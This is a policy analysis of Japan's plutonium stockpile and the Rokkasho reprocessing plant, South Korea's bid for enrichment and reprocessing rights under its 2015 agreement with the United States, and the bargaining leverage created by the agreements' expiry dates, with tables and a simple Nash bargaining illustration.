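Reactors have used less plutonium than the yearly totals might suggest. CNIC's *State of Separated Plutonium* (2025), from a Japanese anti-nuclear group that compiles the official data, reports that utilities loaded and irradiated none in 2020, 198 kilograms in 2021, 629 in 2022, 631 in 2023 and none in 2024. The newest official account, *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) from Japan's Cabinet Office, reports none for 2025. The total for the six years is about 1.5 tonnes. At that rate, Japan would need about 180 years to use up its stockpile, even if it never separated any more plutonium.

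The government counts plutonium as irradiated when a reactor first runs with the fuel containing it. In a year when the government reports none, the MOX reactors may still have run on MOX fuel from an earlier load or on uranium alone.

Japan's domestic plutonium stock rose in 2025, although the country separated none that year. The increase came from a shipment of 32 MOX fuel assemblies from France, containing 1,283 kilograms of plutonium, for the two Takahama reactors. The fuel had to reach Japan before the reactors could use it, but its arrival left the country with more weapon-usable material on its own soil than at any time since 2017.

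The utilities' forecasts have been too high. In February 2022 they expected to use 1.0 tonne of plutonium in fiscal 2025 (April 2025 to March 2026), 2.1 tonnes in fiscal 2026 and about 6.6 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030. They used none in fiscal 2025, and the current plan for fiscal 2026 is 0.7 tonnes.

The problem is worse because two companies with no early way of using their plutonium own over 40 per cent of the utilities' stock. According to the utilities' plutonium plan of February 2026, TEPCO owns 13.5 of their 40.1 tonnes. TEPCO has no reactor licensed to use MOX fuel and has promised only that it will use the fuel in one of its reactors, without saying which. Chubu Electric owns another 3.9 tonnes, which it had intended to use at Hamaoka-4. In September 2026 it said it would withdraw that reactor's application to restart, after an independent committee found that staff had felt pressure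 from senior managers to manipulate earthquake data (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026).

Japan has kept its promise not to exceed the 2018 level and has slowly reduced the stock. Its large reprocessing plant was not operating during that time, so the policy has not yet had its main test.

### Rokkasho's completion date

Japan Nuclear Fuel began building the Rokkasho plant in 1993 and planned to finish it in 1997. It has since postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The latest postponement, in the summer of 2024, moved completion to fiscal 2026, which ends on 31 March 2027. A neighbouring MOX fuel factory is due to be completed in fiscal 2027.

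Equipment problems caused the early delays. The worst problem, in the furnace that melts highly radioactive waste into glass, halted test operations for about three and a half years. After Fukushima the plant also had to meet the new safety standards. The Nuclear Regulation Authority approved the plant's basic design in 2020 and has been examining the details since. Naohiro Masuda, the company's president, said there had been "a gap" between what the company thought it had to explain and what the regulator wanted to know.

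In May 2026 Aomori's governor said the plant "will definitely be delayed" again, while the government's chief spokesman said the deadline still held. By then the company had explained all but 26 of about 700 items. According to Kansai Electric's progress report to Fukui prefecture (2026), the company finished its explanations of the design rules at a meeting on 8 June and expected to need another three or four months to prepare a revised application. The target had not changed, but at a Nuclear Regulation Authority meeting on 7 September 2026, officials were still telling the company to provide comprehensive explanations and to work out how it would inspect equipment it could not examine directly.

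The remaining time looks too short. The company must file the revised application, win approval, finish its inspections and complete a trial run by the end of March. It has proposed testing the glass furnace after the plant is officially complete, but the regulator may not allow that.

Even if the company meets the deadline, the plant will not separate any plutonium in fiscal 2026. Its operators plan to run liquids through the system at the start of the next year and to begin cutting up spent fuel only after that.

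### How many reactors would hold the stock steady

The effect of Rokkasho on the stockpile comes down to one sum:

next year's stock = this year's stock + plutonium separated − plutonium irradiated

Radioactive decay also removes about 0.05 tonnes a year, which is small enough to leave out. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) makes the same calculation for three years, starting from 44.4 tonnes in March 2026:

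- fiscal 2026: 44.4 + 0 − 0.7 = 43.7 tonnes
- fiscal 2027: 43.7 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 43.6 tonnes
- fiscal 2028: 43.6 + 1.4 − 0 = 45.0 tonnes

Under the official plan, Japan would therefore own more plutonium in March 2029 than it does now. The separation figures are maximums, and the commission describes the increase as temporary. But it still called the companies' plan for fiscal 2026 reasonable and did no more than make strong requests about the later years.

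The last column of the table shows how many reactors would stop the stock from growing. It is the plant's planned output divided by the amount of plutonium each reactor uses, rounded up. An official planning paper, *使用済燃料再処理等実施中期計画の変更について* ("Changes to the Medium-Term Plan for Reprocessing Spent Fuel"), gives a standard figure of 2.1 tonnes a year for the four present MOX reactors, or about 0.53 tonnes each.

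| Fiscal year | Spent fuel reprocessed (tonnes) | Plutonium separated (tonnes) | MOX reactors needed to hold the stock steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027 | 70 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2028 | 170 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 2029 | 90 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2030 | 400 | 3.2 | 7 |
| About 2032 | 800 (full capacity) | about 6.6 | 13 |

The first five rows follow Japan Nuclear Fuel's operating plan. The dip in 2029 comes from the replacement of a glass furnace. The 6.6 tonnes in the last row is the projected full-capacity output cited by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. At the rate in the company's plan for 2030, full capacity would yield 6.4 tonnes, but the number of reactors would still be 13.

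Japan's four plutonium-burning reactors would be enough to keep up with reprocessing until fiscal 2029 if they used plutonium at the standard rate. At that rate, they could use the plutonium from about 260 tonnes of reprocessed fuel a year, a third of Rokkasho's capacity. In practice, they are short of MOX fuel. The utilities plan no new MOX loads at Ikata or Genkai in the next three years, and none at any reactor in fiscal 2028.

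If the four reactors reached the standard rate in fiscal 2029 and 2030, the plutonium stock would be 44.7 tonnes in March 2031. If they took 0.7 tonnes a year, as currently planned for 2026, it would be 47.5 tonnes. The higher figure is just above the 2017 level, so Japan would have to slow the plant or break its promise.

Ohma, a reactor under construction at the northern tip of Japan's main island, could change the count. It is designed to run entirely on MOX fuel and would use about 1.7 tonnes a year. With Ohma, ten ordinary reactors would be enough, making eleven in all. Its owner has repeatedly delayed it, and the panel reported in 2023 that the reactor would not start before fiscal 2030.

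The reactors named in the utilities' plan could use 7.1 to 7.7 tonnes a year, depending on whether one or two reactors at Ohi take part. But that includes Hamaoka-4 and Tsuruga-2, and the regulator refused Tsuruga-2 permission to restart in November 2024 because of a possible active fault beneath it. Without those two, the range is 6.0 to 6.6 tonnes. Every other reactor on the list, including Ohma, would have to use MOX fuel for Japan to use plutonium as fast as Rokkasho would separate it at full capacity. TEPCO's unnamed reactor might provide a small margin.

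Even if Japan used as much plutonium each year as it separated, it would still have a large stock, because plutonium takes about four years to get from the reprocessing plant into a reactor. In that time, fuel designers analyse its composition, a factory makes the fuel and a ship delivers it. At 6.6 tonnes a year, about 26 tonnes would be in process at any time, compared with the 9.9 tonnes Japan held at home at the end of 2025. The 2018 policy permits this because it calls for the companies to reduce the stock to the level that Rokkasho needs to operate properly.

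Matching plutonium use to separation would be harder in Rokkasho's first years than in its steady state. Rokkasho would separate up to 5.9 tonnes of plutonium by March 2031, but the MOX factory is expected to process its first 2.0 tonnes only in fiscal 2030. To run Rokkasho at full capacity without the stockpile passing 47 tonnes, the utilities would first have to use up much of Japan's plutonium in Europe, including some held in Britain, for which no fuel factory exists.

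### Whether Japan should stop reprocessing

Critics want Japan to abandon Rokkasho and keep its spent fuel in air-cooled steel casks until it has a permanent burial site. Besides fearing a Japanese bomb, they argue that a large store of separated plutonium could tempt thieves and gives neighbours a reason to want their own. The calculation above supports their more practical complaint that Japan is about to make more plutonium when it already can't use what it has.

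They also argue that nobody responsible for the plant pays for its failures. In *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023), the International Panel on Fissile Materials points out that utilities pay an annual reprocessing fee for the spent fuel they produce, whether or not Rokkasho operates, and pass the cost to their customers. Japan Nuclear Fuel therefore has little financial reason to hurry or to give up.

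Japan's government replies that the country has almost no fuel of its own. It repeated this argument in its June 2026 nuclear white paper, amid concern about supplies from the Middle East (Jiji Press, *Japan White Paper Highlights Importance of Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, 2026). Reprocessing would let Japan get more electricity from uranium it has already bought. The worry about supply is reasonable, but the existing plutonium stockpile has done little to address it. More than three quarters of the stockpile is in Europe, and most of the rest is powder or fuel for reactors that are not running. Uranium is easy to store, so Japan could prepare for an interruption by buying several years' worth of finished uranium fuel.

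The government also says that reprocessing makes waste easier to bury. In a summary of the white paper, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission estimates that reprocessing would cut the volume of high-level waste to about a quarter. It also estimates that the waste would become no more hazardous than natural uranium in about 8,000 years, instead of about 100,000. Japan gets those benefits only if it also deals with the plutonium. A reactor uses up only part of the plutonium in MOX fuel. Spent MOX fuel is hotter than ordinary spent fuel and harder to reprocess, and Japan has no plant that does it. Kansai Electric plans to start sending spent fuel to France in fiscal 2027 for a reprocessing demonstration.

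The most practical reason for continuing, which gets less space in white papers, is that Japan is running out of room for spent fuel. Power stations held 19,880 tonnes at the last count, and their cooling pools are filling. Aomori prefecture accepted fuel at Rokkasho on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it. Under a 1998 memorandum, if reprocessing becomes impossible, Japan Nuclear Fuel must take steps that include removing the fuel. A government that cancelled Rokkasho might therefore have to send fuel back to power stations that have no room for it, and those stations might then have to shut. Storing the fuel in casks would solve the technical problem but would require new local agreements. Kansai Electric has promised Fukui prefecture that it will move fuel elsewhere, and it hopes to have a storage site around 2030.

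Japan relies on the IAEA's findings to answer concerns about proliferation. In June 2026 the agency reported no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear work, and concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use during 2025. Japan also publishes more detail about its plutonium than international guidelines require. For example, its accounts for 2025 show that the plutonium measured at its reprocessing plants was 3.2 kilograms less than the recorded amount, in a year when the plants separated none. Such discrepancies are normal because plutonium sticks to equipment and no instrument is exact.

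The IAEA's finding counters the accusation that Japan is hiding something, but it gives less assurance about a plant that would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent error in measuring that much would be 66 kilograms, about eight times the amount the agency uses for planning, so inspectors would need cameras, seals and constant access as well as good accounts. A clean record also cannot show what a future Japanese government would do with plutonium it legally owned.

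Like Japan, Germany sent spent fuel to France and Britain for reprocessing. It later stopped and used the plutonium in its reactors, and its latest declaration lists no separated plutonium. This shows that a country can use up its stock without building a plant to separate more. Japan could not do so quickly, because it has fewer suitable reactors running and much more plutonium stuck in Britain.

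The critics have the better argument about the next decade. Japan could delay reprocessing at Rokkasho and make MOX fuel from the plutonium it already has, and it would lose very little energy. Their argument is weaker on the spent fuel in Aomori, because their plan needs the agreement of the prefecture, which has been promised something else.

### What caused the 2018 policy

The timing suggests, but does not establish, that the notice clause led Japan to reduce its stockpile. Washington had reportedly asked for a smaller stockpile before it gained the right to end the agreement on six months' notice, and Japan announced a reduction two weeks after Washington gained that right. Kono's complaint about instability shows that at least one senior minister took the new risk seriously.

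The order of events fits a threat less well. If the United States had wanted to use the clause to force a policy on Japan, it would have done best to secure that policy before 17 July, while it could still offer a calm continuation as a reward. Instead, it let the date pass first. The threat was also hard to believe, because ending the agreement would have hurt American suppliers and an important ally, put the approvals in legal dispute, and left Japan with the plutonium.

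Several other causes contributed to the change. The National Security Archive traces American criticism of Japanese reprocessing to the Obama years, well before anybody could have given notice. China was complaining too. The 2016 law had already given the industry minister power over how much Rokkasho would reprocess, so officials had to decide how to use that power. The archive also reports that Kono played an important part. He had opposed reprocessing for years before he became foreign minister, and American concern gave him a good argument against colleagues who favored it.

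North Korea may have mattered as much as any of these. Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore on 12 June 2018, five weeks before the agreement continued, and the United States was asking North Korea to give up its plutonium. That request was awkward while Japan, a neighboring US ally, held enough plutonium for thousands of bombs and planned to separate more. It would have been awkward whatever the terms of Japan's agreement. But the evidence that North Korea mattered is mostly the timing, as is the evidence that the notice clause did.

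The policy suggests that any pressure on Japan was limited. Japan promised to stay below a level it was not then in danger of exceeding, and it gave no date for reducing the stock. It kept Rokkasho and all its approvals. The clause probably made Japanese officials more willing to offer Washington something, but there is no good evidence that it made them give up anything they wanted. The United States has been free to give notice ever since but has not done so, and Japan's current plan allows the stockpile to grow again from 2028.

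## South Korea since 2015: the joint study and the attempt to reopen the terms early

In 2015 South Korea accepted a procedure instead of the kind of approvals Japan had, which Japan could keep by leaving its agreement alone. South Korea therefore needed the procedure to produce a decision, which depended on the Joint Fuel Cycle Study of pyroprocessing and on the High Level Bilateral Commission. The two governments approved the study's report in 2021, but it reached no conclusion on feasibility, and by then the commission had not met for three years. South Korea got its next American promise on enrichment and reprocessing in November 2025, from a summit about trade, investment and defence.

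### What the joint study tested

The Arms Control Association reported that the two governments agreed on the study at the end of 2010 because neither knew enough to judge whether pyroprocessing made technical or economic sense on an industrial scale. Under the plan, as JAEA described it in 2014, researchers would test whether the process worked in the laboratory from April 2011 to 2013. Over the next five years they would process kilograms of spent fuel and start making new fuel from the recovered metal. In the last three years they would finish the new fuel and irradiate it in a reactor.

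The second phase could not begin until the agreement on technology transfer took effect in July 2013. The main nuclear agreement dated from 1972, before US law had a category for sensitive nuclear technology, so it had no rules for transferring it.

The Idaho National Laboratory carried out the American work on spent fuel. Two of its researchers describe the work in a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Engineering Scale Pyroprocessing Activities in the United States* (Fredrickson and Yoo, 2023). The laboratory processed about 26 kilograms of spent oxide fuel in nine runs. It mixed the recovered plutonium and similar heavy elements with depleted uranium and zirconium, made the alloy into test specimens of fast-reactor fuel, and irradiated them in its Advanced Test Reactor. Researchers then examined the results.

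The laboratory had to use whatever spent fuel was available. Some came from an American test reactor that ran on mixed plutonium and uranium, and the rest came from two early power reactors, one in Belgium and one in Illinois. Both power reactors had closed by 1987, so their fuel had cooled for much longer than most of South Korea's.

The tests are good evidence that the chemistry works from start to finish, but weak evidence about how a commercial plant would perform. JAEA put South Korea's output of spent fuel at more than 700 tonnes a year, which works out to 26 kilograms about every twenty minutes. Pyroprocessing also works in batches, and Fredrickson and Yoo note that nobody in the United States has taken it beyond engineering scale, whereas several countries have run conventional reprocessing plants commercially.

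South Korea had planned to move faster. Its atomic research institute built a facility to run the whole sequence without spent fuel. South Korea intended to follow this with a plant for 10 tonnes of real spent fuel a year, then a 100-tonne prototype by 2025 and a prototype fast reactor by 2028, but it has built neither prototype.

Safeguards were another unsolved problem. The 2015 agreement makes timely detection of diversion one of its conditions for consent. In a conventional reprocessing plant, operators dissolve the fuel in acid and collect the solution in a tank. Inspectors can measure the liquid's volume and density, take a sample and calculate how much plutonium has entered the plant. They cannot do this with pyroprocessing, because the fuel never becomes one uniform liquid. The plutonium ends up in solid fuel, molten salt, molten metal, casting scrap and residue stuck to the equipment,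 and the operator has to account for it in each place. In 2023, Fredrickson and Yoo still listed this accounting among the obstacles to commercial use.

### An unpublished report

A steering committee of American and South Korean officials approved the final report in late summer 2021. According to South Korea's science ministry, the report described the research and its results and contained a proposal for further work, but no conclusion about feasibility (Kim Bong-su 2021, *Official Approval of Korea-US Joint Research Report on Spent Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing Technology*).

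Other news coverage was more enthusiastic. KED Global's *US, Korea approve nuclear fuel recycle technology* (2021) described a report of about a thousand pages which found the technology ready for follow-up research aimed at commercial use. The article also reported that the team could process 4 to 5 kilograms of fuel at a time. Aju News also reported a recommendation for follow-up research leading to commercial use. The ministry denied that the work had entered a demonstration phase or that there was any positive conclusion on technical or commercial grounds.

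These accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since a proposal for more research can be presented as progress or as a failure to decide. The ministry belonged to the steering committee and had the report, so its account deserves more weight. But it served under President Moon Jae-in, who was phasing out nuclear power, and it had little reason to encourage the project.

Outsiders could not check the joint study's report because both governments had agreed to keep its contents secret. Fredrickson and Yoo explain that American officials treat details of electrorefining as sensitive and that few papers from the study have appeared. Even the report's scope is unclear. Kim first wrote that it covered fast reactors as well as pyroprocessing, but in a later article, *10 Years of Research and Reexamination?* (2021), he wrote that the report did not review them. This matters because the promised reduction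 in waste depends on fast reactors.

Neither government has published a finding on cost. South Korea had spent roughly 700 billion won on the technology by then. Supporters wanted about 600 billion won more, while opponents said the money would mainly keep researchers employed. On 29 September 2021, the ministry opened a review by nine outside experts to decide whether the research should continue. The ministry also acknowledged that the United States still worried about proliferation.

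In 2015 Countryman told the Senate that the two governments would consider consent in 2021. They approved the report that year, but there is no public sign that they then considered whether to allow a plant.

### Three meetings of the commission

The High Level Bilateral Commission held its first meeting in Seoul on 14 April 2016, World Nuclear News reported. It met again in January 2017 and August 2018, according to Orta, and regular meetings then stopped.

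Orta blames the gap on a dispute between Westinghouse and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-owned reactor operator, over who owned the technology in South Korea's export reactors. The dispute took up diplomatic attention and held back joint export projects. But Westinghouse did not sue until October 2022, so the lawsuit can't explain the first four years of the gap. Moon's nuclear phase-out probably contributed, because it gave his government less reason to press for permission to build new fuel plants.

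Park Robyug, South Korea's chief negotiator, had hoped the commission would let his country make requests every year. In practice, the commission's inaction mainly hurt South Korea, because the United States already had the consent right it wanted and lost nothing without a decision.

Companies made more progress on fuel supply, one of the commission's four subjects. In February 2025 Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power signed a ten-year contract to buy enriched uranium from the American company Centrus. The US Export-Import Bank later offered South Korean operators up to $1.8 billion to buy fuel from another American supplier.

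### The promise of November 2025

Presidents Donald Trump and Lee Jae Myung met in South Korea in October 2025. On 14 November (13 November in Washington), their governments issued a joint fact sheet covering tariffs, investment, defence and nuclear cooperation. In it, the United States said it "supports the process that will lead to" South Korea's "civil uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing for peaceful uses". It qualified this support as "consistent with the bilateral 123 agreement and subject to U.S. legal requirements".

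This went further than anything American officials had said before. Orta recalls that in 2013 Robert Einhorn, who had led the American negotiators, described Washington's position as "not now" rather than "no, never". Countryman told senators in 2015 that the agreement prejudged nothing, but the words "will lead to" do prejudge the outcome, at least politically.

The promise placed little legal obligation on the United States. It was made in a fact sheet, not a treaty, and it offered support for a process without saying how long that would take or what kind of plant the United States would accept. The reference to the existing agreement kept all the 2015 conditions in place, and the reference to American law kept the requirement that officials make certain findings before giving consent.

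Corker predicted in 2015 that a later administration would find it hard to refuse. Trump did move towards approval, but he did so while negotiating a much larger deal, not because the research had succeeded or because South Korea had invested too much to be refused.

Trump had also announced that South Korea could build nuclear-powered submarines. The fact sheet confirmed American approval and said the two countries would work on "avenues to source fuel". After that, the press and some officials often discussed submarines, enrichment, reprocessing and revising the nuclear agreement as one subject, although they require different approvals.

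### Three separate approvals

The table sets out the possible routes. The legal requirements come from the 2015 agreement and the US Atomic Energy Act.

| Route | What it could give South Korea | What the United States would have to do | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent under the 2015 agreement | Enrichment of US-obligated uranium to below 20 per cent; pyroprocessing of US-obligated spent fuel | Consult, agree in writing and make the security findings required by law | No vote. For reprocessing, officials report to two committees and wait 15 days of continuous session |
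| An amended agreement | New terms, such as advance consent written into the treaty | Negotiate and sign a new text, with the president's finding that the risk is reasonable | Review for 90 days of continuous session; a law is needed to block it |
| An arrangement for submarine fuel | Fuel for naval reactors | Make a separate agreement for military use | The president must submit this too |

South Korea could obtain most of what it wants by the first route. The 2015 text allows for advance consent, so the two governments could give a plant long-term approval without rewriting the treaty. The United States has so far not decided in South Korea's favour.

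An amendment could remove conditions that South Korea dislikes, such as the 20 per cent limit or the rule that plutonium must stay mixed with other elements, and it would be harder for a later administration to reverse. But it would require a full review in Congress, where members could reopen the whole agreement. The fact sheet's wording fits the first route better, but The Korea Times' *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (2026) described the two countries as discussing revisions to the agreement.

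Submarine fuel needs its own arrangement whichever route the civil talks take. Article 13 of the 2015 agreement forbids the use of transferred material and equipment "for any military purpose". Some of Lee's advisers have suggested low-enriched fuel like that used in French submarines, but Orta points out that this would not help, because the ban applies to any military use, whatever the enrichment level. The ban doesn't cover uranium with no American link, but South Korea can't enrich it at home, and other suppliers also commonly require peaceful use.

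South Korea would also have to make arrangements with the IAEA. Article 14 of its safeguards agreement allows a country to take nuclear material out of normal inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor, because navies don't want inspectors following their submarines. It is difficult to assure the agency that the fuel goes into the submarine and comes back out.

It would help South Korea to keep its request for a civil enrichment plant separate from its search for naval fuel. If it pursued both at once, opponents could reasonably ask which of the two the plant was for.

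### The talks of 2026

Lee's government had formed a negotiating team by January 2026. On 30 January four Democratic senators, including Markey and Jeff Merkley, wrote to Trump that his support reversed Washington's "long-standing bipartisan policy to prevent the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technologies".

Formal talks began only in June, seven months after the fact sheet. Allison Hooker, the US under secretary of state for political affairs, met First Vice Foreign Minister Park Yoon-joo in Seoul on 2 and 3 June. Park Ji-won (2026) reported some progress on the submarines, including a "shared understanding" about them (*S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). Yoo Shin-mo, diplomatic correspondent of the South Korean news agency Newspim, expected many obstacles in the rest of the talks (*핵잠, 농축·재처리 협상 출항했지만*, "Submarine, Enrichment and Reprocessing Talks Set Sail, But", 2026).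 By mid-July, Yoo was reporting that the working-level talks on enrichment and reprocessing were in trouble and moving much more slowly than expected.

The two sides had planned a second round for July but set no date. Prokerala's *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio* (2026), citing Yonhap news agency, attributed the delay to Washington's preoccupation with the Middle East and other matters. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, raised the matter with Secretary of State Marco Rubio in Manila on 22 July, in short conversations before and after a meeting with Japan. That he had to raise a presidential commitment in this way suggests Washington was in no hurry to act on it.

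By September the nuclear talks had become tied to the $350 billion that South Korea had promised to invest in the United States as part of the summit package. Kim Seon-min (2026) reports in *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'* ("Nuclear Plants Trip Up a 272-Trillion-Won Investment at the Last Minute") that a memorandum on $200 billion of investment was ready to sign when nuclear questions delayed it.

One disagreement was over whether to use Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor or South Korea's APR1400, and another was over participation in a pyroprocessing project. Kim reported that the American side was reluctant to let South Korea hold a share and wanted to tie reprocessing to the investment.

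Either country could use that link as leverage. Washington could use South Korea's wish for reprocessing to get better terms on the investment, and Seoul could hold back money until it had its approvals. One possible compromise is for South Korea to help pay for a recycling plant in the United States. The Trump administration already supports such plants, and the American company Oklo plans a fuel centre in Tennessee costing up to $1.68 billion. South Korea would gain experience and perhaps a share of the product, and the United States would not have to approve a plant on the Korean peninsula.

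South Korea's other asset is its nuclear industry. In October 2025 Shim urged the government to use it as leverage, because the United States wanted many new reactors and South Korean companies could build them on time and within budget. Trump aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. The South Korean company Doosan made steam generators and other major components for the two newest large American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

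The Americans agree that they need South Korean companies but have not accepted that they must give consent in return. In October 2026 a US official visiting South Korea called its companies' participation "almost mandatory" and said the existing nuclear agreement was not an obstacle (Park Ji-won 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). South Korean companies were already working on American projects, so Seoul has less leverage than Shim supposed. To use it, Seoul would have to threaten to hold its own companies back from contracts they want.

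### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Yoo Shin-mo reported expectations that this would make the submarines and the enrichment and reprocessing rights harder to obtain. The day after that report, Park Soo-chan (2026), in *'팩트시트 이행' 1년간 한발짝도 못 나가* ("Not One Step Forward in a Year on the Fact Sheet"), singled out submarine fuel as an issue where results could now be hard to achieve. The headline exaggerates slightly, since the June talks had taken place, but a year after the fact sheet South Korea had neither a new approval nor a revised agreement.

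Congress would still have to pass a law to block an amended agreement, and Democrats could not override Trump's veto unless many Republicans joined them. But Democrats will control the committees that hold hearings and question officials. They can also try to add conditions to spending or defence bills that the president needs, as Congress did in 2015 over technology exports to China.

Congress has less control over consent under the existing agreement than over the other routes. If the administration still wants to keep its promise, the election gives it a reason to use consent and avoid an amendment. It could also use the election as an excuse to do nothing, which would do Washington little harm because the agreement runs until at least 2035.

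### The Saudi precedent

On 23 July 2026, the day after Cho spoke to Rubio, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, which could not take effect until Congress had reviewed it. The agreement made an exception to the gold standard, the promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel that Corker had wanted from partners. Within days, Yoo Shin-mo asked what the agreement would mean for South Korea.

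Washington's best answer to the comparison with Japan had been that only places that already had the technology received advance permission to reprocess. The Saudi agreement weakened that answer. South Korea could ask why a country with 26 reactors and decades of IAEA inspections should wait if the United States was willing to leave enrichment open for a newcomer with no power reactors.

The Saudi agreement is a weaker precedent for South Korea than it may seem. Leaving out the gold standard does not in itself permit enrichment. South Korea's 2015 agreement left it out too, and eleven years later South Korea still had no permission to enrich. The Saudi agreement must also contain the usual American consent right unless the president formally exempts it. It would be a strong precedent only if Washington went on to approve an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia.

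The South Korean case already shows how concessions spread. Corker had predicted that Saudi Arabia would cite South Korea's terms, and by 2026 South Koreans were examining the Saudi terms. The United Arab Emirates, which gave up both enrichment and reprocessing, also has a clause entitling it to terms no less favourable than its neighbours'.

### The case for South Korean enrichment

South Korea's best argument is that it imports all its enriched uranium, much of it from Russia. Trade figures cited by Orta show 45 per cent coming from Russia in 2024. But they also show 32 per cent coming from Canada and Australia, which have no commercial enrichment plants, so the figures are a poor guide to who enriched the uranium. A Yonhap report that year put dependence on Russia at more than 30 per cent, which is still a lot to replace. In May 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian uranium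 for its own reactors, and South Korea has since begun to buy less from Russia too.

In 2015 Countryman could answer that the world had spare enrichment capacity. That answer is weaker now that Western utilities are all trying to avoid the same large supplier. But a South Korean plant would take years to build and would still depend on imported natural uranium. Long-term contracts, larger stockpiles and stakes in foreign plants would help sooner. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power has owned 2.5 per cent of a French enrichment plant since 2009, and in August 2025 it signed a non-binding memorandum to explore investment in Centrus's expansion. The United States has put about $3 billion into new enrichment capacity, which it says will supply reactors abroad as well as at home.

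The argument for reprocessing is weaker. South Korean nuclear plants held about 19,110 tonnes of spent fuel in 2024, and storage at the Kori and Hanbit sites will be full by the early 2030s. A law passed in February 2025 calls for a central storage facility by 2050 and permanent disposal by 2060. Utilities therefore have to find room for the fuel within a few years, long before anyone could build a commercial pyroprocessing plant and the fast reactors it requires. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power is having dry storage casks designed and hopes for regulatory approval by 2027.

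South Korea also objects to getting less favorable terms than Japan. The objection is understandable, since both countries are close US allies with large nuclear industries and good recent inspection records. But Japan's plutonium stockpile makes it a poor model for reprocessing.

### The proliferation case

Opponents worry most about South Korean support for nuclear weapons. Polls regularly find that about seven in ten South Koreans favour having them. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that the country might build its own if the North Korean threat worsened. Lee's government asks for enrichment and reprocessing only for peaceful uses, but a plant would outlast his presidency.

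South Korea also tried to acquire a reprocessing plant in the 1970s. After the United States withdrew some of its troops early that decade, President Park Chung-hee's government secretly decided to develop nuclear weapons. According to JAEA, the government negotiated with France, Canada and Belgium for a reprocessing plant, a research reactor and a fuel plant. The United States pressed the three suppliers not to sell and threatened to end civil nuclear cooperation. South Korea gave up the plan in 1975 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for an American promise to keep troops there.

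That threat worked partly because South Korea depended on imported technology. An enrichment plant would reduce this dependence and shorten the time needed to make a weapon. A large power reactor needs fuel worth 100,000 to 120,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment, each year. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,500 units, based on the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. So if its operators reconfigured it, a plant just big enough to supply one reactor could make material for about twenty bombs a year. Inspectors would very probably notice the change but could not stop it.

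The 1992 declaration with North Korea also remains an obstacle, although JAEA notes that it is not legally binding, and South Korea could reasonably argue that it should not be the only one to comply.

Supporters answer that a government determined to have a bomb would not need a commercial fuel plant, and that South Korea has much to lose from sanctions and a break with Washington. Those are good reasons to think South Korea would not use a plant for weapons under present conditions. They are less reassuring about a crisis in which South Koreans doubted that the United States would defend them and so most wanted the option of building a bomb.

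South Korea could ease its fuel problem without that risk by buying a larger share of an enrichment plant in the United States or France, with a guaranteed portion of the output and no access to the centrifuge technology. That would address most of the concern about Russian supply without any change to the 2015 agreement. But it would not give South Korea equality with Japan, so a government that sees the issue as one of national standing may not accept it.

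## What the expiry dates changed, and for whom

Nuclear trade with South Korea, China and Japan continued without a break past all three expiry dates, so no one learned how much harm a lapse would do. The dates mattered because of what each side expected to happen if talks failed.

| | South Korea, 2014–15 | China, 2015 | Japan, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default at expiry | Lapse | Lapse | Continuation on the same terms |
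| Who stood to lose from a lapse | Both: South Korea needed American parts, and American suppliers needed the orders | Mainly American companies with reactors under construction | Nobody by default; a notice to end the agreement would have threatened Japan's approvals and American sales |
| What Washington asked for | The guarantees in the 1978 law, and no new enrichment or reprocessing | Tighter control of technology exports, and IAEA safeguards | No new treaty terms; reportedly, a smaller plutonium stockpile |
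| What the partner asked for | Advance consent, secure fuel supply and easier exports | Less American say over reprocessing and enrichment, its position since the 1980s | No change |
| What Washington got | The guarantees, and the right to keep refusing | Assurances written into the treaty, and safeguards | A Japanese policy statement outside the treaty |
| What the partner got | Routine research, easier exports and a joint commission | Conditional advance consent | All its existing approvals |
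| What they postponed | Enrichment, and pyroprocessing beyond the laboratory | The procedures China needs before it may reprocess | Any limit on reprocessing, and a date for cutting the stockpile |

In each case the governments postponed the hardest question about plutonium. Two of the agreements would have lapsed without renewal and the third continued automatically, so the default rule seems to have had little effect on whether they postponed it. It had more effect on how the two sides divided everything else.

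### A bargaining example

This example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the United States and a partner can share a gain of 100 if they agree on new terms. If the talks fail, the United States is sure of a payoff *a* and the partner is sure of *b*. Agreement therefore adds 100 − *a* − *b* to what they would have anyway. If they split that surplus equally, the American share is:

*a* + (100 − *a* − *b*)/2 = (100 + *a* − *b*)/2

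The partner gets the rest. The equal split is a simple case of a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

With *a* = 40 and *b* = 10, the surplus is 50 and each side takes 25 of it. The United States ends up with 65 and the partner with 35. The United States does better only because it can more easily afford to walk away. Other values give other results:

- *a* = 10, *b* = 40: the United States gets 35 and the partner 65.
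- *a* = 10, *b* = 10: each gets 50. Failure would be a disaster for both, so neither can use it against the other.
- *a* = 35, *b* = 65: the surplus is zero, and there is no reason to negotiate.

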